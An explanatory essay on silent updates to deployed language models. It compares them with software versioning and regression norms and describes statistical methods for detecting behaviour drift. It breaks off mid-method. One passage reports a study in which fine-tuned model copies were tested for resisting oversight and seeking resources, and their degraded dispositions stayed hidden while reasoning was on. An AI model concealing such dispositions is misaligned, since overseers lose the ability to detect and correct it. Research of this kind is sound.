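# Do unannounced changes to deployed AI models break their developers' published commitments?

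## How a deployed model changes and what its developer publishes

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run large language models on their own servers and sell access to them. A customer's software sends text to a named model, usually through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another), and receives text in reply. The developer can change how its system produces that reply at any time, with or without announcing it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change that materially affects how a deployed system behaves towards its users and that the developer does not publicly disclose. Developers also publish information about their models, including test results, usage rules, version names and withdrawal dates. Customers plan around this information, and regulators and researchers use it as evidence. Whether a silent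 update breaks a commitment depends on what changed and what the developer had already published.

In late August 2025, software built on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, could get worse answers than before while still requesting the same model by the same name. Anthropic eventually found three bugs in its infrastructure, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). A routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. A misconfiguration on some servers corrupted part of the model's output between August 25 and September 2. The third bug was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip, and affected a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks.

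The company had changed nothing in its own code. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) contrasts the company's position with that of a firm that relies on an ordinary software library. Each new version of a library has a number, and the firm can test it before adopting it. A hosted model can change without a new version number or a chance for the firm to test it first.

### The layers of a deployed system

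An answer depends on more than the model itself. Requests reach a model either through an app, such as ChatGPT or the programming tool Claude Code, or directly through the API. An app adds material to the user's words, including earlier turns of the conversation, so a change to the app alters the model's input. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete the model's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, which made the tool seem forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed it on April 10, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Customers who called the same models directly through the API were unaffected.

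The next step, routing, determines which model and which machine handle the request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower one for harder problems, and a router that picks between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and the user's stated intent. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as when users switch models, so the same question can go to a different model a few months later. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model.

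The system then puts a system prompt, or standing instructions, ahead of the user's text. One new line in it can change the length, tone or quality of every answer. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models, and withdrew the line on April 20. Not every such change is the company's decision. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the platform X with a modified system prompt. xAI's side blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

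Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen a model's inputs, outputs, or both. On Claude Fable 5, Anthropic uses them to catch requests in certain areas of biology and send them to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Tightening or loosening a classifier changes which model answers, or whether any does, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it has kept adjusting these safeguards since launching Fable 5. Software that calls the API may get a refusal, and the customer can arrange for Anthropic to retry the request on another model. Filters on the same model can also differ between sellers. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure cloud applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API has no such filter.

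The request then reaches the model's weights, which are billions of numbers learned in training. The model uses them to calculate, from the text so far, a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Further training, or fine-tuning, typically changes all of the weights at once, and training on one subject can change answers on another.

The hardware stores and multiplies a model's weights at a chosen numerical precision. Quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer bits to save memory and money, can change which of two almost equally likely words the model produces next, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Together AI runs gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, in a format called MXFP4, while its competitor Groq does not disclose the precision it uses.

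Reasoning effort controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. Lower effort makes answers faster and cheaper but sometimes worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, the reference page for a July 2026 model, lists six settings from none to max, with medium as the default. Customers who don't choose a setting get whatever default the developer picks. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium on March 4, 2026, because long thinking had made the program look frozen, and reversed the change on April 7 after users objected.

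Abraham and Bucknall sort what can change in a deployed model into a model layer (the weights, including their quantization), a system layer (prompts, classifiers, routing, computing budgets) and a surface layer (the differences between chatbot and API). In their view, governance frameworks concentrate on the model layer, while many changes happen in the system layer.

### Aliases and snapshots

A customer chooses a model by naming either a snapshot or an alias in the request. A snapshot is a fixed version with its own identifier. OpenAI offers snapshots for GPT-5.6 Sol "so that performance and behavior remain consistent", and the same phrase appears in *GPT-6 Astra*, its page for a newer model. An alias is a pointer that the developer may move to a newer model. OpenAI's alias `gpt-5.6` currently points to `gpt-5.6-sol`. Its alias `chat-latest` follows whatever model ChatGPT is using, and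 OpenAI moved it in June and again in August 2026. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

A model name's format doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or an alias. Snapshot names used to include a date, as in `claude-sonnet-4-20250514`. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that since the Claude 4.6 generation, the undated name refers to a snapshot, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` is fixed while the older `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias. Customers often misread these names, and Anthropic lists the error as a common misconception.

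Researchers can also miss this distinction. Chishti and colleagues cite a finding by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as written fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, and say this happened without any version change. Chauvin and colleagues note, more exactly, that the comparison was between explicitly different versions. A customer using a moving alias could have seen the drop without changing anything, while one who had pinned the March version would have seen it only after switching.

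Even when a customer pins a snapshot, however, parts of the system around the model can change. Anthropic commits not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, which occasionally produces "minor differences in observable behavior". This is version drift, in which the model behind the name stays the same but the way the developer serves it changes. Product drift occurs when the developer replaces, redirects or withdraws the model behind the name.

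### What developers publish

When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, safeguards and limits. A shorter version is called a model card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 is forty pages long, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 is more than two hundred. A card covers the system as the developer tested it, and a customer cannot always match that system to a name in the API. For example, OpenAI's card refers to `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, but Abraham and Bucknall could not tell from it which of the two, if either, corresponds to the snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. A developer may also have a safety framework, which applies across its models and sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer will test for and what protections it will put in place if it finds them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness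 Framework.

The usage policy governs what customers may do with the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each apply theirs to the whole service rather than to a particular version, so the rules can change while the model stays the same. The terms of service are the contract between developer and customer, and they can restrict what customers may find out. For example, Cohere, a Canadian developer, forbids benchmarking in its terms.

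A behaviour specification states how a developer intends its models to act. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 revision of the Model Spec that added a section on being clear about capabilities and dropped guidance for older models. OpenAI calls the Spec a "living document". A revision to it does not prove that any deployed model behaves differently.

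Changelogs are dated lists of a developer's changes. They mostly cover launches and prices, but some entries describe changes to models already in use. On February 3, 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Changelog* that GPT-5.2 now ran about 40% faster and that the model and its weights were unchanged. On March 13, it reported a fix to GPT-5.4's image encoder, which converts pictures into a form the model can use. OpenAI kept the model's name and said that some image tasks might improve and that customers did not need to do anything.

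A deprecation page lists the models a developer will withdraw, when it will withdraw them, and what customers can use instead. OpenAI writes in *Deprecations* that affected customers "will always be notified by email" and in its documentation, and it gives advance notice so that they have time to switch.

### Three separate questions

Complaints about unannounced updates often conflate three questions: whether the system's behaviour changed, whether the developer disclosed the change, and whether the developer had promised to act differently.

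A single odd answer is weak evidence that a model's behaviour changed. Models normally pick each token partly at random. The probabilities themselves also vary slightly between identical requests, because a server processes many customers' requests together and the mix affects the arithmetic, and because successive requests may run on different chips. Chishti and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write a database function, and its code passed every test one day but failed a test for safe encoding the next. They thought this suggested an unannounced change in infrastructure. Chance would explain the result about as well, since they ran each prompt only three to five times. They also used the web interface, so a change to the app could have caused the difference.

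Chauvin and colleagues collected far more data. Every hour for more than four months, they sent a one-letter request to 189 endpoints (each a single model at a single provider) and compared the probabilities that came back. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, none of them on OpenAI's own API. Thirty-four of the suspected changes involved models with freely downloadable weights, which many companies host, so hosts rather than the original developers probably made most of these changes. The method cannot show whether a change came from new weights or new hardware.

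Anthropic explained the lower reasoning effort in Claude Code through a dialog inside the product as it rolled the change out. It describes no such notice for the deletion of old reasoning or the new prompt line, and it published its account of the causes after it had fixed both problems. In the 2025 case, users were reporting worse answers in August. On September 12, Anthropic reported on its public status page that it had identified the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025), and it published a full account five days later.

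Whether a change broke a commitment depends on what the developer had published at the time. The September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* recommended snapshots for production use "to ensure consistent behavior". A customer who had followed that advice might call the corrupted output of late August a broken promise. Anthropic might answer that the advice concerned which model a name points to, and that the name still pointed to Sonnet 4. The same dispute doesn't arise over `chat-latest`, because OpenAI tells customers that it will regularly update the model behind that name.

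Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A developer that withdraws a model before the date it gave can break a commitment even if it announces the withdrawal, and an unannounced change may break no commitment if the developer never published anything about the layer it altered. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI, two hosting companies, said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A Nebius customer who noticed different answers would have learned little about the cause from that reply, and would still have had to check what Nebius had committed to keep the same.

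## When software documentation binds a vendor

Software companies and their customers have argued for decades over what an update may change, and engineers have arrived at two conflicting rules. Under the first, a vendor must support what it has documented and may change anything else without notice. Under the second, if a vendor breaks observable behavior that its users rely on, it must repair it, even if the behavior was never documented.

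### Documentation as the contract

Programs that run on Windows call functions in the operating system to open files, draw menus and so on. Microsoft documents many of these functions for outside developers and keeps others for its own use. Microsoft's *Calling Internal APIs* warns that one group of internal functions may change between releases of Windows, and possibly even between service packs (bundles of fixes issued between releases), and tells developers to use the public equivalents. An undocumented detail may stay the same for years, but developers can't count on it. *A Warning and a Caveat*, in the fifth edition of the standard reference book *Windows Internals*, says that external interfaces such as the Windows API are not subject to incompatible changes.

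The Microsoft engineer Raymond Chen has collected cases in which developers relied on undocumented behavior. One customer's program edited the history that Windows XP kept for its standard dialog boxes in an undocumented part of the registry (the system's database of settings). Windows 7 stored the history differently, so the program stopped working. The customer's representative asked for the new format and offered to pass on a strong warning against using it. In *If what you're doing is undocumented, it's not guaranteed to keep working*, Raymond Chen (2016) says he replied that the last warning had not stopped the customer from complaining.

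How long a behavior has stayed the same makes no difference under this rule. Raymond Chen (2017) describes a value that programs could find in a certain processor register, a small storage slot, when they started. The value had been the same for 19 years and then changed. Microsoft had never put it there deliberately. The compiler had happened to keep the value in that register, and in the twentieth year it used the register for something else.

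Semantic versioning, often called SemVer, turns the same idea into a numbering scheme. Tom Preston-Werner, a cofounder of GitHub, wrote the original specification. A version number has three parts, as in 3.1.0. Under SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, a developer first declares a public API, in documentation or in the code itself, and then raises one part of the number with each release:

- the last part (3.1.0 to 3.1.1) for bug fixes that don't affect compatibility
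- the middle part (3.1.0 to 3.2.0) for new features that leave existing uses working
- the first part (3.1.0 to 4.0.0) for any incompatible change to the public API

Under Semantic Versioning, a customer whose program needs a feature introduced in 3.1.0 can accept any release from 3.1.0 up to, but not including, 4.0.0 and expect the program to keep working. The developer must never alter a version after releasing it, and must publish even corrections under a new number. Before removing a feature, the developer should mark it as deprecated in at least one earlier release, so that users have time to move. Versions that begin with zero are for initial development and may change in any way at any time.

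SemVer's rules depend on the declared API, so a change that breaks a customer's program but leaves that API intact doesn't require a new major version. The specification is more flexible when a release has accidentally departed from the declared API and a huge audience has come to depend on the result. Restoring the intended behavior would strictly be a bug fix, but the specification advises that a new major version may be best, because the vendor should use the version number to warn the people affected.

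### Observable behavior as the contract

That exception partly supports the rival view, whose best-known statement is Hyrum's Law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. It holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever the vendor promised. Speed is a typical example. A vendor may guarantee nothing about how fast a function runs, but customers still build systems that break if it slows down. The law predicts what users will depend on, but it doesn't settle whether the vendor or the customer should bear the loss when that behavior changes.

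Microsoft has often kept programs working even though they relied on undocumented details of Windows. In *When programs grovel into undocumented structures…*, Raymond Chen (2003) recalls a program that searched Windows's internal memory for one item and assumed that the next item was the one it needed. In Windows 2000 the compiler placed the items in a different order, and the program crashed. Chen spent most of a week building a decoy for it to find. Another program read a stray value from an unrelated part of memory, and he spent about two days faking that value. These were commercial products from major companies, and Chen kept them working because people blame Windows when their computers crash after an upgrade.

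When a vendor asked Microsoft to restore an undocumented function, the product team refused, answering, "Unsupported APIs are unsupported." In *Thanks for informing us that you know about the compatibility issue* (2015), Raymond Chen explains that the request made a workaround unnecessary because it showed that the vendor was still maintaining its program and had time to fix it. Microsoft kept the documentation rule as a matter of principle but made exceptions where users would otherwise suffer.

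The developers of Linux, a free operating system, made it a rule to protect users when changing its kernel, the central part that manages hardware and runs other programs. The kernel documentation's *Handling regressions* calls "We don't cause regressions" the first rule of kernel development and collects statements by Linus Torvalds, who leads the project. In 2020 Torvalds wrote that the rule had never been about documented behavior, only about whether a change "breaks user workflow". He also rejected the defense that the behavior was undefined or that a program had worked only because of a bug. In 2019 he reversed a change that had no bug and made disk access more efficient, exactly as its author intended. The change had exposed an old fault in an unrelated part of the system, which caused one user's upgrade to fail.

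The Linux kernel's rule against regressions is narrower than a promise that nothing will change, which Torvalds wrote in 2017 would rule out any changes. Developers may alter any interface so long as nobody notices. A new result in an automated test is a warning sign, but a change counts as a regression when it stops a user's setup from working. For example, when the kernel stopped reporting some information about running programs, developers put zeros in its place so that older software could still read the file that had contained it. In January 2026 Torvalds named two main exceptions. One is a serious security hole that developers can't close without breaking something for users. The other is a regression that users report only years later, when most people have come to rely on the new behavior.

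In its documentation, the Linux kernel project also asks developers to try to fix a severe regression within two or three days of identifying the change that caused it, and to consider undoing that change. None of this is legally enforceable, and the kernel's license disclaims any warranty. Torvalds enforces the rule by refusing code from people who ignore it.

### The documentation warranty

Companies that sell software by subscription usually accept a legal duty to make it work as documented. A typical example is Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* (2026), in which the business software company warrants that its services "will perform materially in accordance with the applicable Documentation". A vendor that gives this warranty is liable for the main functions it describes, but not for every behavior its customers have come to rely on.

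Salesforce can also rewrite its documentation, which it defines as its usage guides and policies "as updated from time to time". If it removed a feature and deleted the page describing it, the service would again match its documentation. Salesforce limits this with a separate warranty that it will not materially decrease the overall functionality of the services during a subscription. But the word "overall" probably lets it drop one feature while adding others, even if a customer bought the service for the dropped feature.

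The remedy is modest too. A customer who proves a breach can give 30 days' written notice and, if Salesforce has not fixed the problem by then, end the contract and recover prepaid fees for the remaining term. The agreement allows no other remedy for breach of these warranties. It also bars customers from using the services to monitor the services' performance or functionality, which would make a gradual decline harder to prove.

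OpenAI sells its models on similar terms. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation". It has since revised the agreement, but it kept the same warranty in a version for US government customers. The General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, approved that version on April 30, 2026.

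The 2025 agreement defines documentation broadly, as any documentation OpenAI gives the customer or makes publicly available. Unlike Salesforce's definition, it doesn't mention later updates, though OpenAI separately reserves the right to update the services. The agreement also disclaims any guarantee that the models' output will be accurate or that the services will meet a customer's expectations, but this disclaimer is subject to the documentation warranty, so it should not cancel a specific statement in the documentation. A customer could therefore base a claim on a page that described a setting wrongly, but would struggle to base one on answers that had merely become worse. Features labeled beta, preview or early access get even less protection, since OpenAI says they may change at any time without notice and accepts no liability for them.

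### Sony and Apple

Sony and Apple both faced disputes after changing consumer devices that people already owned. Sony announced that it was removing a feature it had advertised, while Apple altered something it had never specified and didn't disclose the change.

When Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in November 2006, the console had an option called "Install Other OS", which let owners run Linux on it. Sony described the feature in its own materials. On April 1, 2010, a few days after announcing the change, Sony released system update 3.21, which removed the option, citing security concerns. Owners could refuse the update, but they would lose other advertised functions, namely access to Sony's online network and the ability to play new games that required the latest software.

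Owners brought a class action in federal court in California, *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation*. Sony's license had warned that updates might cause some loss of functionality. The trial court dismissed the case in 2011, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit revived part of it in January 2014, including claims under California's consumer protection laws. Sony denied wrongdoing but eventually settled for $3.75 million, with each owner able to claim up to $65. Because the case settled, no court made a final ruling on whether Sony was entitled to remove the "Other OS" feature.

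In January 2017, Apple released iOS 10.2.1, an update to the iPhone's operating system that limited the processor's peak speed on certain models, including the iPhone 6 and 6s. The limit prevented some of the sudden shutdowns that happened when worn batteries could not supply enough power for short bursts of heavy use. Apple did not clearly tell owners that their phones might become slower. In December 2017, Primate Labs, which makes speed-testing software, published scores that pointed to the slowdown. Apple then confirmed it, apologized, and cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29.

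Apple had never published a minimum speed for an iPhone with an old battery, so a customer with only a documentation warranty would have had little basis for a claim. But Italy's competition authority fined Apple €10 million in 2018, partly because the company had pressed users to install updates without adequately explaining their effects. In February 2020 the French consumer protection authority, the DGCCRF, announced that Apple would pay €25 million for a misleading commercial practice by omission, because it had not told owners that updates could slow their phones.

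In the United States, Apple agreed in 2020 to pay between $310 million and $500 million to settle a class action, *In re Apple Inc. Device Performance Litigation*, and another $113 million to settle with more than 30 states. It admitted no wrongdoing in the class action. Apple's update affected far more devices than Sony's, so the gap between the companies' settlements doesn't measure how serious each change was. The French and Italian decisions show that a vendor can be liable for changing an undocumented quality of its product if it withholds information that owners need. But they rest on consumer law, which may not give the same protection to a business that buys access to an AI model.

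### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Much of a hosted AI service is ordinary software, and the documentation rule suits that part well. A developer documents the request format, the fields a customer can set and the errors that may be returned. If it renames a field without warning, customers' programs fail, and anyone can compare the old page with the new behavior. The same is true of settings. If OpenAI's page still gave medium as the default reasoning effort for GPT-5.6 Sol, but requests that left the setting blank began to run at low effort, the service would no longer match its documentation. The main dispute would then be over whether the difference was material.

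Retirement dates are even easier to check, because a customer can compare the published date with the day requests to the model begin to fail. Software vendors have long handled withdrawals this way, and SemVer's advice to announce a deprecation before removing anything closely matches the notices that AI developers publish.

AI developers number their models in a way that looks like semantic versioning (SemVer), but a move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 doesn't tell a customer whether existing prompts will still work. OpenAI also repaired GPT-5.4's image encoder under the same model name, and SemVer doesn't allow changes to a released version. This was no breach, because OpenAI never said that it followed SemVer and it announced the repair, but a customer used to software libraries could still have expected a new number. Model snapshots come closest to SemVer's fixed releases, although developers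 can change parts of the system around them.

The comparison is weakest for the model's answers. The documentation for a sorting function states that it puts a list in order, so a programmer can work out the correct result for any list. Nobody can write such a description for a language model. Its documentation covers prices, accepted inputs, maximum lengths and settings, and describes the model's strengths only in general terms. Suppose a law firm tests several models on finding risky clauses in contracts and pays for the one that catches the most. After an update, the model catches fewer. The developer never documented how many it would catch, so under the documentation rule it was free to make the change, even though the firm had chosen the model for that ability.

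In ordinary software, undocumented behavior is usually peripheral. Microsoft can tell developers to stop using an internal function because a public one does the job. The law firm has no documented alternative. Nearly everything it bought would count as undocumented, so a rule meant to discourage risky shortcuts would leave its normal use of the product unprotected.

Hyrum's Law applies especially strongly to language models because users can observe, and come to depend on, the tone, length and layout of a model's answers, its willingness to answer, and its typical mistakes. Almost any update will disrupt some user's prompts. If every observable behavior were a commitment, a developer would break a commitment whenever it corrected an error that some customer had worked around.

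Torvalds's narrower test, whether a change broke something that a user was actually doing, looks more promising, but hosted models only partly meet the conditions it depends on. Kernel developers can often reproduce a failure, trace it to a single change and undo that change. A model's answers vary even without an update, so one customer's complaint is much weaker evidence that an update broke something. A developer also usually can't undo one effect of retraining and keep the rest. Restoring the old model would disrupt customers who had already adapted to the new one, which resembles the second of Torvalds's exceptions.

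The Linux approach fits better where a developer has changed something around the model. Claude Code's 100-word limit and its lowered default effort were each a single change that Anthropic could identify and reverse, much as a kernel developer would. Torvalds makes an exception for security holes, and an AI developer may similarly need to tighten a safety classifier quickly to stop a dangerous use, even if some legitimate requests then fail. But he allows the exception only where the developers could not keep the legitimate use working. That is a demanding standard for a classifier, which will nearly always block some harmless requests by mistake.

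A developer could narrow the gap by documenting more of what its models do. For example, it might publish a model's error rate on a fixed set of contracts and commit to keeping the rate below a stated level for as long as the model is on sale. Customers could check the rate by measuring it repeatedly, even though individual answers vary. Under a warranty as broad as OpenAI's, the developer could be obliged to meet the published figure, which also gives it a reason to describe its models' behavior cautiously.

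## What counts as a behaviour change

A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions without having changed, so two different answers don't establish a change in behaviour. The definition has to cover all the answers a model might give and how often it gives each one. Chauvin and colleagues treat two versions of a service as equivalent only if they produce the same distribution of responses for every prompt. A behaviour change is any shift in that distribution. If a model wrote a working database query on 80% of attempts and now does so on 75%, its behaviour has changed.

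Under this definition, a shift counts as a behaviour change regardless of how much it matters. A model that starts using "large" more often than "big" has changed its behaviour, and so has one that stops answering medical questions. Whether a change is large enough that the developer must report it is a separate question for AI law.

The definition also requires the inputs to stay the same. For a company that calls an API, the input is the text it sends plus the settings it chooses. The developer's system prompt and safety classifiers are part of the deployed system, so the system's behaviour changes if a new classifier blocks requests that were previously answered. If the company rewrites its own prompt, or its users start asking harder questions, the answers may get worse even though the system hasn't changed.

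A model's settings can hide a change in its behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. He tested whether the copies sought extra resources, resisted human oversight or helped with harmful requests. When the copies reasoned before answering, their answers looked normal, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same copies gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. A customer who tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed a change that affected customers who had turned reasoning off to save money.

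### Telling a change from noise

Kaplan recommends first comparing two batches of answers from the same unchanged model to measure how much they differ by chance. He notes that in one well-known study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same version gave different answers to 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions. An observed difference of a few percentage points could therefore be due to chance.

Suppose a company can mark each answer as a pass or a fail, for example by running the code that the model writes. It tests the model in March and again in June to see whether the pass rate has fallen from 80% to 75%. Even if the model had not changed, there would be a more than 40% chance that two tests of 100 calls each would differ by at least five points.

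To find out how many calls it needs, the company chooses two error rates. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, usually 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a real change of the chosen size, usually 80%. The standard formula then gives the number of calls in each wave:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 1,090

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-positive rate and the 80% chance of detecting a real change. The middle term measures how much pass-or-fail results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small changes take many calls to detect. Detecting a fall from 80% to 78% would take about 6,500 calls in each wave. The calls also have to be independent, and a thousand calls spread over ten prompts provide little evidence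 about any other prompt.

Repeating the check makes a false alarm more likely. If the company runs twenty independent weekly checks at the 5% level on an unchanged model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Running each check at the 0.25% level brings that chance back below 5%, but the company then needs nearly 2,100 calls per wave to keep the same power.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test that can run continuously. It works like a gambler betting that the model has changed. For each new prompt, the test scores one answer from the original model and one from the current model, then places a bet based on the scores so far. If the model hasn't changed, the bets should gain nothing on average, so the gambler is unlikely ever to reach twenty times the starting money. The test reports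 a change if the gambler does reach that amount, which keeps the false alarm rate at 5% however often anyone checks. The tester can also set a tolerance so that small shifts don't count. The test needs answers from the original model, so after the developer replaces that model, a customer can only use answers they have already saved.

Failing to detect a change is weak evidence that nothing changed, especially in a small test. A company that measured 80% in two waves of 100 calls each could not rule out a ten-point fall. Kaplan's method therefore includes reporting how large a change the test could have missed.

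### When users change instead

Users also judge answers against their expectations, which can rise. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Voters pick the better answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. Every vote in the data was on a pair of models with fixed versions.

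The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, and those who joined later were harsher from their first vote. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change.

Harder questions could produce the same pattern. The rise persisted when the researchers controlled for language, difficulty and subject, but the data contained no prompts or answers, so they had to rely on labels for all three. Even so, the result makes growing complaints alone weak evidence of a change. Developers can't dismiss complaints either, because Anthropic later confirmed the causes of those about Claude Code in 2026. A better check is to show people old and new answers side by side without saying which is which, since rising expectations should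 affect both equally.

### GPT-4 in 2023

In the summer of 2023, many users thought GPT-4 had become worse, and a study from Stanford and Berkeley seemed to prove them right. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared OpenAI's March and June snapshots of the model in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In the first version of the study, they asked each snapshot whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and the June snapshot was much less accurate.

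Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. When they ran the test on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Because the original test used only primes, this change in guessing looked like a loss of mathematical ability.

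In a revised version, Chen and his coauthors used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. A model that always guessed "prime" would score 50% on this test, so GPT-4's March version did more than always guess "prime". But the revised test was easier than the one used by the critics Narayanan and Kapoor, who had left out numbers with small factors. Most of the composites in the revised test were probably even or divisible by five.

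Narayanan and Kapoor objected more broadly that the study showed changed behavior, not lost capability. A capability is something a model can do with the right prompt, while its behavior is what it does with a particular prompt. Developers build most capabilities in long, expensive training runs, then adjust behavior with much cheaper fine-tuning.

The revised results partly support this objection. Asked to think step by step, the March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version wrote about four. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Much of the gap therefore came from the June version ignoring an instruction to show its reasoning. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, less of the June version's code ran as written for a similar reason, because the model added text around it. In *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James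 Zou, one of the study's authors, told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were getting better or worse.

The distinction between capability and behaviour may not help a customer. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warned that changed behaviour can break a product as badly as lost capability can. A program that ran GPT-4's output directly would have failed in June even if the code inside the extra text was perfect. A behaviour change therefore doesn't have to involve a decline in ability, and it can even be an improvement. GPT-3.5 got better on the prime test, which could have disrupted software that expected short answers.

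### One model name, a year apart

The 2023 study compared two snapshots that OpenAI had labeled as different. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested a single snapshot, `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, on September 14, 2025, and again exactly a year later. The model played a venture investor deciding whether to invest and how much. Each prompt contained the same pitch for an AI language-learning tool and a short profile of the founder.

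Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. This gave 216 profiles, and Facchini ran each one 25 times, for 5,400 calls per wave. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical on the two dates, so a changed prompt can't explain the results.

The model invested in every founder, but it gave graduates of Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua more than graduates of three less prestigious universities. The gap averaged €16,950 in 2025 and €12,966 in 2026. Facchini also reports the gap as Cohen's d, which divides it by the standard deviation of the amounts, and this fell from 0.47 to 0.37.

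Whether this fall is statistically significant depends on what counts as an independent observation. If every call counts separately, the fall is significant (p = 0.029 after correcting for the nine effects Facchini tested). But the study used only 36 founder names, and the model's responses varied by name, so calls with the same name were not fully independent. Facchini's stricter analysis accounts for this and finds no significant fall (p = 0.084 before the correction and 0.585 after it).

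The evidence for a change therefore comes from a joint test of all nine effects, which covered the founder's university, gender and origin. The pattern of effects differed between the two waves (F(9, 35) = 3.29, p = 0.005). A difference this large would occur in about one in 200 comparisons if the model had not changed. The largest single shift was in the preference for founders with French names over those with White American names, which fell from 0.30 to zero, but this shift also fails the stricter test on its own.

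Facchini repeated the test five weeks after the second wave. The elite-university premium was 0.38, almost the same as in September, and none of the nine effects had detectably changed. For four of them, including that premium, the change over the year was at least four times the change over five weeks. For three others the two changes were similar, so ordinary variation between runs could explain both.

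One repeat is not enough to show how much a model's results normally vary. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol's premium rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. GPT-4.1's results may vary less, but without more repeats, Facchini's evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

The study also can't show what caused the change. Facchini interprets it as version drift, such as new infrastructure or safety filters around the same model, but it could also be product drift, with a different model behind the same name. The answers would look the same either way. Facchini's review of provider documents found a dated example of each elsewhere. In July 2026 Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights, and in October Google redirected requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash`. Facchini's software also did not save the name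 of the model that answered in 2025, so only the saved code shows which model it requested.

### Detecting changes from outside

Tests that need thousands of calls are too expensive for most people who want to monitor many models. Chauvin and colleagues report that one project, which ran standard tests on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Researchers have since found cheaper methods that look for tiny statistical traces of a change instead of measuring how well the model performs.

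**Token probabilities.** Some APIs return the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens along with the answer. Chauvin and colleagues use these in a method called log probability tracking:

1. Send the letter "x" several times, ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithm of each likely token's probability.
2. Do the same later, and average the values for each token in each batch.
3. Measure the distance between the batches by taking the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then averaging these differences.
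4. Shuffle the results from both batches at random, split them into two new groups and measure the distance again. Repeat many times.

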